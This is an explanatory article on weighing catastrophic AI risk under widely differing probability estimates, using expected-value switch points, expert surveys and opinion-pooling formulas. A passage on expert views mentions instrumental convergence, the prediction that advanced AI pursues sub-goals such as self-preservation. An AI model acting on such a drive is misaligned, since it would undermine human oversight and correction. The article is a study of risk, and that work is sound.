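# Weighing catastrophic AI risk when probability estimates range over orders of magnitude

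## The decision problem and the terms used to describe it

Catastrophic AI risk here means the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Informed people disagree about how likely this is, with some putting the chance below one percent and others above fifty. Before this disagreement ends, if it ever does, governments and AI companies have to decide how fast to build, which safety measures to require and whether to stop. Decision theory, the part of philosophy and economics that deals with choice under uncertainty, offers several methods for making such decisions. Some reduce the estimates to one number, while others use the whole range to find an option that performs acceptably across it.

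### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry connects credence to action through bets: at a credence of 0.8, it is acceptable to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The connection is loose, because a person who hates gambling may turn down a cheap ticket on something she firmly believes. It is even looser for an AI catastrophe. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, so betting behaviour is little help in checking these credences, and decision-makers mostly have to rely on the credences people report.

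P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Speakers differ on which event and time span it covers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) take it to refer typically to human extinction within the 21st century. They distinguish this from the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. The same person can give very different figures for the two. Someone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 20% chance if it does, gives extinction by that route a 10% chance. If the 20% is quoted without its condition, the two figures look like a disagreement between two people.

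*Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends abandoning the term because people use it for different questions and end up talking past each other. That seems a fair complaint about careless use, but anyone deciding whether a safety measure is worthwhile still needs some idea of how likely the harm is. The practical remedy is to state the event, the period and the conditions along with the number.

### Risk, ambiguity and disagreement

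The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical and semi-technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, the probability of that event, and a decision made with known probabilities. "Halving the risk" uses the probability sense. When decision theorists contrast risk with ambiguity, they mean a decision made with known probabilities, such as a bet on a fair die. Strictly speaking, probabilities are almost never known outside textbooks, but an engineer with long failure records for a component can usually treat its probability of failure as known. AI forecasters are much more like an engineer estimating how often a new kind of component will fail.

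Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The first contains 50 of each color, and the ratio in the second is unknown. A person may well put the chance of drawing red at 50% for both urns, despite knowing much less about the second. Ellsberg's point was that how well information supports an estimate is separate from the estimate itself. That support depends on the amount of information, its type, its reliability and how far it points the same way. A large body of conflicting evidence can leave a person as unsure as a small body of evidence would.

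Disagreement is distinct from ambiguity. Two forecasters can hold precise credences of 1% and 40% without either facing any ambiguity. The ambiguity arises for a third person who has to act and can't tell which of them to believe. Ellsberg counted widely differing expectations among the outward signs of a highly ambiguous situation. *Deep uncertainty*, a term from policy analysis, covers both conditions. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview by the American research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A decision-maker faced with disagreement may still avoid ambiguity if she has good reasons to trust one forecaster more, or a formula for combining their estimates that she is content to act on.

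Some of the disagreement may also come from using one number to express different states of mind. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of an observer who has seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. Those sides suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star, but depending on the unseen sides, the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Lohn suggests that experts on AI report three quantities that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who reports a single probability of 25% could have no ignorance at all (0.25 for, 0.75 against) or be almost wholly ignorant (0.001 for, 0.003 against, 0.996 unknown).

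Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold gap. The arithmetic allows both groups to have seen the same strength of evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005, and to have differed only over the evidence against it. Nobody asked them the questions that would show whether they did. The conversion can also be challenged, because it divides the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence and leaves out the ignorance. Someone who split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would turn the second expert's 25% into almost 50%. This objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that equal probabilities can rest on very unequal knowledge. Methods for deciding under disagreement differ on whether that should change what a decision-maker does.

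### A running example

The following numbers are illustrative. They make the methods comparable and are nobody's forecast. The unit is one year of GDP, and the zero point is a world in which AI development goes ahead and no catastrophe follows. A catastrophe costs 150, a figure in line with estimates of what people would give up to avoid a risk of death. Its probability if development simply continues is p, and p lies somewhere between 0.1% and 50%. The decision-maker has three options:

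- Continue: carry on as before, at no extra cost and with the full risk.
- Safeguards: spend 3 on safety measures that halve the probability of catastrophe.
- Halt: stop development, which gives up benefits worth 30 and removes the risk.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, the orthodox view is that one should prefer the option with the greatest expected value. Every outcome in the example is a loss, so this means preferring the smallest expected loss. The rule doesn't allow extra caution about large disasters. If every death counts equally, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death is worse under this rule than a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths. Many people would still rather avoid the second, which is one reason other rules exist.

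Continue has an expected loss of 150p. Safeguards halves the probability, so its expected loss is 3 + 0.5 × 150p, or 3 + 75p. Halt has a loss of 30 whatever p is.

A switch point is the probability of catastrophe at which the best option changes from one to another. At that probability, the two options have equal expected losses. Continue and Safeguards tie when 150p = 3 + 75p, which gives p = 4%. Safeguards and Halt tie when 3 + 75p = 30, which gives p = 36%. So Continue has the lowest expected loss below 4%, Safeguards from 4% to 36%, and Halt above 36%.

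| Option | Expected loss | At p = 0.1% | At p = 4% | At p = 36% | At p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 150p | 0.15 | 6 | 54 | 75 |
| Safeguards | 3 + 75p | 3.075 | 6 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Halt | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Research on medical decisions uses the same calculation. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model gives the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives a version in which the threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the share of the risk that treatment removes and the harm of the disease. (A further factor allows for patients who mind the two harms unequally.) With a cost of 3 for Safeguards, an effectiveness of 0.5 and a cost of 150 for a catastrophe, the formula gives 3 / (0.5 × 150), which is again 4%.

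The medical model also has a middle option when a diagnostic test is available. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* that the test splits the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats immediately above the upper one. In the AI example, without Safeguards, the choice would switch from Continue to Halt at 20%. With Safeguards, it switches from Continue to Safeguards at 4% and from Safeguards to Halt at 36%. The parallel is not exact, because a test supplies information while Safeguards lowers the risk directly, but in both cases the switch points depend on which options are available.

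People also disagree about thresholds. For tuberculosis that does not show up under the microscope, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2% to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. Two doctors who agree on a patient's chance of having the disease can therefore disagree about whether to treat. Similarly, suppose two people both put p at 10% for AI, but one thinks a halt gives up benefits worth 30 and the other thinks only 10. The first should prefer Safeguards, which has an expected loss of 10.5, while the second should prefer Halt, which now loses 10.

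### When the size of the gap matters

Suppose the experts' estimates ranged only from 10% to 15%. At 10%, the expected losses are 15 for Continue, 10.5 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt. At 15%, they are 22.5, 14.25 and 30. Safeguards has the lowest expected loss throughout this range, so the experts' disagreement would not affect the choice.

A range from 0.1% to 50%, by contrast, contains both switch points. Halt's expected loss is 200 times Continue's at 0.1%, while Continue's is two and a half times Halt's at 50%. Each of the three options is best somewhere in the range, so a decision-maker who says only that p lies within it cannot yet rule out any of them by expected value.

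The width of a range doesn't by itself determine whether it matters to the decision, however. Estimates of 3% and 5% are close, but they favour different options because they fall on either side of the switch point at 4%. Estimates of 0.1% and 3% both favour Continue, even though they differ thirtyfold. The 250-fold gap between Lohn's sceptical and concerned groups, if their figures stood for p, would span the switch point at 4% but not the one at 36%, so the groups would disagree about whether to pay for safeguards and neither would favour a halt. A forum question, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, asks whether such estimates need to be precise enough to place p relative to a single threshold, within an order of magnitude, or more finely. In the running example, the decision-maker only needs to know whether p is below 4%, above 36% or in between.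 With other costs, the boundaries and the precision she needs would change.

### The difference an option makes

A high probability of catastrophe is not by itself a reason to choose any particular measure. The choice depends on how much the measure changes that probability and how much loss it causes. Moving from Continue to Safeguards reduces expected loss by 75p and adds 3, assuming the safeguards remove half the risk. If they removed only a tenth, their expected loss would be 3 + 135p. Safeguards would then tie with both Continue and Halt at a probability of 20%, and at every other probability one of those two would have a lower expected loss. Safeguards would in effect drop out as an option, even though nobody's p(doom) had changed.

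The post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization* goes further and argues that the starting level of risk hardly matters. It describes lowering the risk from 10% to 1% and lowering it from 99% to 90% as tenfold increases in the expected value of the future. That is true only of the second, which raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%. The two changes are still equal in absolute terms, because each removes nine percentage points of risk, worth 13.5 in the example. But many measures remove a share of the existing risk, so their value depends on the starting level. Halving a risk of 50% saves 37.5, while halving a risk of 0.1% saves 0.075, far less than the 3 it costs.

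Published estimates cannot always be used directly as p in this table, because p is the probability of catastrophe *if development continues without new safeguards*. A forecaster who says 3% may have assumed that governments will step in and halve the danger, in which case the right value of p is 6%. In this example, a p of 3% favours Continue, while a p of 6% favours Safeguards. A decision-maker who used the 3% forecast as p would therefore reject safeguards on the basis of a forecast that assumed they would be adopted.

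### What the example leaves out

Four simplifications keep the arithmetic short. There is one decision-maker, much like the benevolent social planner whose willingness to pay for safety Growiec and Prettner calculate, though in reality firms and states choose separately, and a halt in one country need not stop laboratories in another. The decision-maker chooses once and cannot revise the choice after learning more. All costs are known. The cost assigned to a catastrophe is always 150, which treats human extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity as equally bad.

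The last simplification, that a halt removes all of the risk, strongly affects the comparison. If Halt removed only four-fifths of the risk, its expected loss would be 30 + 30p, and it would be better than Safeguards only if p exceeded 60%, which is above the top of the range.

The methods for deciding under disagreement all use the same three rows of losses. Pooling uses a formula to combine several people's values of p into one, so the decision-maker can read the losses at a single probability. Expected-value analysis picks the option with the smallest loss at that probability and tracks how the switch points move when the costs change. A related dispute, about the bottom of the range, is whether a small chance of a loss much larger than 150 should be given full weight. Imprecise probability keeps the whole interval and compares the options at every p inside it. Maxmin expected utility,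 a rule for people averse to ambiguity, ranks options by their largest expected loss over the interval. Minimax regret subtracts the smallest loss at each p from every option's loss at that p, then picks the option whose largest difference is smallest. Robust decision-making varies p, the costs and the effectiveness of the safeguards together to find an option that does acceptably well across most combinations. Acting in stages drops the assumption of a single decision date and includes the value of what the decision-maker could learn before choosing again.

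## How far the estimates spread, and why

Informed people have given estimates close to both ends of the running example's range, 0.1% and 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites more extreme estimates from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, at effectively zero. Individual estimates like these show the range of opinion, but the best evidence of how common each view is comes from surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments.

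### Recent estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts such as computer scientists and economists every month, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

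To get a single figure from these medians, a decision-maker needs her own credence in rapid progress, q. If she treats slow and rapid progress as the only two possibilities, her chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 2% + 8% × q. This reaches 4%, the switch point between Continue and Safeguards in the running example, when q is 25%. Its maximum is 10%, well below the 36% at which Halt takes over. However, p should probably be somewhat higher than this, for two reasons. LEAP's question leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. Some panelists also expected warning events to bring protective rules before deaths reached a tenth of humanity, whereas p is the probability without new safeguards.

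AI researchers as a group give higher numbers. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,052 replied. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The general question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1% and 25%. In the running example, a researcher at the lower quartile should choose Continue, while those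 at the median and the upper quartile should choose Safeguards.

The previous round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a median of 5% on the same question, so the median doubled in fourteen months. Opinion probably changed much less than that. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 47% of those who answered this question in 2023 had already said at least 10%. In 2024 the share was 51% across all three versions of the question. That small increase was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

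People who work on AI safety are even more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential-risk work gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the lowest was 5%. If we used these figures as p, none of the 59 should choose Continue.

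The lowest group median comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates also varied widely within groups, with AI experts' quartiles at 0.25% and 12%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters also gave lower estimates than domain experts for extinction from any cause by 2100, with a median of 1% compared with 6%.

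| Group and date | Event and period | Median | Spread or mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 10% | Quartiles 1% and 25%, mean 18.3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | Quartiles 14% and 50%, mean 34% |
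| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Upper quartile 1% |

### Different events, dates and wordings

Some of the spread in the table comes from people answering different questions. In LEAP, the estimates varied widely with the size of the harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only a 1% or 5% chance, depending on the scenario, that a tenth of humanity will die by then. Superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher chance, 70%, so their low extinction forecasts don't mean they believe AI is harmless.

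Estimates of "catastrophic" risk can also differ because studies define the word differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which questions experts over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. LEAP's estimates for the same year are far lower, at 0.08% to 1%, but its threshold is roughly 800 million deaths. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

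Public statements also vary in their dates and conditions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger and Irving may not disagree if Irving has a longer period in mind. Williams's figure is the closest of the three in kind to p because of its condition. By contrast, one of Hanania's readers suspects that some optimistic forecasts already allow for governments banning or curbing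 the technology.

Small changes in wording can matter too. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to random groups of researchers. The general version covered any AI advances that cause extinction or similar disempowerment. A narrower version covered only cases caused by human inability to control AI, so the outcome it described cannot be more probable than the general one. Yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the general version. The share of people who said at least 10% differed by only four percentage points (51% against 47%), which may be chance. Even so, a reader who saw only the medians would think the narrower risk was twice as likely as the general one.

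The form of the answer may have a much larger effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods describes a result that Karger and colleagues published in 2023. One group of respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. If AI researchers responded the same way, their 5% or 10% would fall far below every switch point in the running example. AI Impacts doubts that they would, partly because it knows of only one such result. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI give estimates similar to those of researchers who haven't, or somewhat higher. That reply seems reasonable, since people who have thought about a question a lot have had more chances to notice that they meant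 a much smaller number.

### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants. The concerned participants were all domain experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main forecast was for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

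The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The often-quoted 0.1% and 25%, which Lohn also used, are therefore from before the discussion. In percentage points the gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, and many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their changes. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how common either view is. Their failure to converge is more informative, because they had time, a structure for debate and the explicit task of finding where they differed.

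The gap doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. One of the best questions the institute found will be settled by 2030, and the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

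They differed over what happens after that. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when things go wrong and how badly. But the institute changed both the period and the outcomes, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed. The timing still matters for a decision made now, because someone who expects the danger in the 25th century can leave most precautions to people who will know more.

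The pace of AI progress accounts for some of the spread but probably not most of it. LEAP's experts gave a forecast for 2100 that was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Dividing a 250-fold gap by five still leaves a 50-fold gap. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

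Part of the remaining disagreement comes from a difference in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that other species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Both groups can point to a long history of precedents, but they disagree about which precedents apply to AI.

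The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Small differences in confidence at each step can multiply into a very large difference at the end. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at a 33% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives each a 30% chance arrives at 0.24%, which is more than a hundred times lower, even though their estimates for each step differ by less than a factor of three.

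People can also disagree about which outcome requires a long chain of events. One reader of the institute's summary noticed that the concerned group, in describing its own position, said that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depends on five things going right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 67%. The sceptics left this point out when they described the concerned group's position, which slightly weakens the finding that the groups understood each other. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent will inevitably need a longer argument. The reply was that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against this one.

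### Who answers

A public event at Harvard University shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Before the event, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection, along with changes to the question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Self-selection must also affect the safety leaders' figures, since many of them presumably took up the work because they thought the risk was serious. Interviews with AI company staff have the same weakness. In a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, covered in SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google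 DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Palisade says that safety team members are over-represented and that it found interviewees through its own contacts.

Selection is harder to demonstrate in the AI Impacts surveys. Only 15% of the people the group contacted in 2023 took part, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. It also found that researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. But it also weakens the case for treating the median as expert judgement, because people who had barely considered the subject gave the same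 median.

The sample probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, those who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Their beliefs fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation. 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of the term. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. Field's correlations fit both explanations. Safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, and most of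 them came from one fellowship programme.

Adding respondents doesn't help much if they repeat one another. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their estimate of 10% matches the latest median for human researchers, but Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published expert polls.

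### Whether accuracy favours either camp

One way to choose between forecasters is by their track records. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while domain experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%.

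Short-run accuracy so far favours neither the higher nor the lower risk estimates. Domain experts gave the higher estimates and also the more accurate forecasts described above, but over all 38 questions they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. The institute also compared individual participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero.

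The forecasters' record so far would be a weak guide to catastrophic AI risk in any case, because four AI benchmarks are a small sample and someone can foresee fast progress without knowing whether it will lead to disaster. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. That result fits the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, but the results on the AI questions went against it. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030.

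### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They begin with how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to the accident records of similar drivers, a *reference class* of past cases. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids strike by combining records of many small impacts with a physical model. Narayanan and Kapoor contend that AI extinction has no useful reference class, because it is too unlike anything that has happened, and no validated theory, because the unknowns concern technology and governance. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might deserve trust if she had a record of success on similar questions.

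They argue that no such record is available for rare events, and support this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never gives a figure below 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet the two would get almost the same score under a scoring rule, which grades probabilities against what happened. To be 95% sure that F scored better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors.

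These totals assume that F and G forecast different sets of events. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only when the true probability is below 1%, and a similar calculation for the logarithmic rule gives about a hundred thousand forecasts, roughly a thousand of them about the rare events. That is far fewer, but still many more than the XPT's 38 resolved questions, few of which resembled human extinction.

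Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high estimates. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, but only a small one for overestimating rare events, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the upper part of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about why estimates might be too low. The forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which suggests that this question deserves attention too, although underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating danger.

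Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy also rests on the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government therefore needs a justification it can explain to the public, especially for burdensome measures such as restricting open releases of AI models. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments.

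AI Impacts replies that there is no alternative to guessing about the future. A government that rushes or regulates a technology is betting on the size of the benefits and harms. In the running example, a government that chooses Continue while refusing to discuss p acts as if p were below 4%, provided it accepts the costs in the example and goes by expected value. Its choice implies only a range of probabilities, and under a different decision rule it may not imply any probability.

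This reply shows that declining to give a number isn't neutral, but not that a survey median is a good number to use. AI Impacts does say that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that combining forecasts doesn't help much if most forecasters share the same biases. Both may be right, since an official's private guess can share those biases too.

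An unreliable estimate leads to a wrong choice only if the error crosses a switch point. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a policymaker who believes the risk is 1% when it is really 0.01%, an error that would not change the choice in the running example. Mistaking 0.1% for 10% would lead to wasteful spending on safeguards, and the opposite mistake would mean skipping a worthwhile precaution. Current estimates are too scattered to rule out either error.

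Readers of the essay raised two further problems. The first is that the baseline for p is unclear. For an asteroid, the baseline is what happens if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a useful product, so it is hard to say what development without safety measures would look like. Anyone estimating p would have to decide which precautions "carrying on as before" already includes.

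The other problem is that the same uncertainty affects arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation. If the probabilities are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they may be too uncertain to support that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. But continuing development imposes a possible risk on people who have not agreed to it, so the principle doesn't clearly favour one side. They do support some policies, namely those that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards option in the running example would fail that last test, because it costs more than it saves when p is very low.

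## Combining conflicting estimates

Pooling merges several estimates of p into one, but the result depends on the formula. Suppose a decision-maker trusts two experts equally, and one puts p at 0.1% while the other puts it at 50%. Two popular formulas give pooled estimates of about 25% and about 3%. In the running example, Safeguards is the better option at 25% and Continue is better at 3%, so her decision depends on which formula she uses.

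### The formulas

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), the philosophers Dietrich and List review three ways to pool probabilities: arithmetic averaging, geometric averaging and multiplication. Surveys also often report a median.

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the two experts' estimates is (0.1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.05%. At that probability, the expected losses are 37.6 for Continue, 21.8 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt.

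The median is the middle estimate. With only two experts, it is halfway between their estimates, so it is also 25.05%. If a third expert says 2%, the median becomes 2%, which favours Continue, while the arithmetic mean is 17.4%, which favours Safeguards. The median would stay at 2% even if the most worried expert went from 50% to 99%. Using the median therefore protects the decision-maker from one extreme estimate, but it also means she ignores how worried that expert is.

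Combining estimates by the geometric mean of odds means converting each probability to odds, taking the geometric mean of those odds, and converting the result back to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

1. Convert each probability to odds. For 0.1% this gives 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001, and for 50% it gives 1.
2. Multiply the odds and take the square root (with three experts, the cube root, and so on). The result is 0.0316.
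3. Convert back to a probability: 0.0316 / 1.0316 = 3.07%.

At a probability of 3.07%, the expected losses are 4.6 for Continue, 5.3 for Safeguards and 30 for Halt. Continue has the lowest expected loss, but it is only 0.7 lower than that of Safeguards, whereas at 25.05% Safeguards has an expected loss 15.8 lower than that of Continue.

The estimates are converted to odds first because the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe don't add up to 100%. If two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 50%, the geometric mean is 2.2%. The geometric mean of their probabilities of no catastrophe, 99.9% and 50%, is 70.7%, so the two means add up to only 73%.

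The formulas can lead to different choices even when the experts' estimates are much closer together. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, which again fall on either side of the 4% switch point. But the median and mean of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024, 10% and 18.3%, are both above 4%, so a decision-maker who relied on that survey would choose Safeguards with either.

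### What each formula assumes

The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one expert has the right model and the decision-maker has no idea which. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, the overall probability is 25.05%. Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge, and one says it has a 50% chance of collapsing under the next lorry while the other says one in a million. The geometric mean of odds gives a 0.1% risk, which a driver with an urgent delivery might accept. But if she can't tell which engineer is competent, the chance that the bridge will collapse under her is 25%.

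The geometric mean of odds, also called logarithmic pooling, suits experts who have weighed the same evidence and made separate mistakes. Each expert's log odds would then be the correct figure plus an error, and taking the geometric mean of the odds averages the log odds, which tends to cancel the errors. Lohn suggests this method for experts who read the same articles about AI risk and come to different conclusions.

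A common objection to the arithmetic mean is that it barely responds to low estimates. If the sceptical expert went from 0.1% to one in a billion, the mean would fall only from 25.05% to 25%. The geometric mean of odds has the opposite problem, because the same change would take it from 3.07% to 0.003%. An expert who said exactly zero would force the pooled figure to zero whatever the other expert said. (Unless the other said 100%, in which case the formula gives no answer.)

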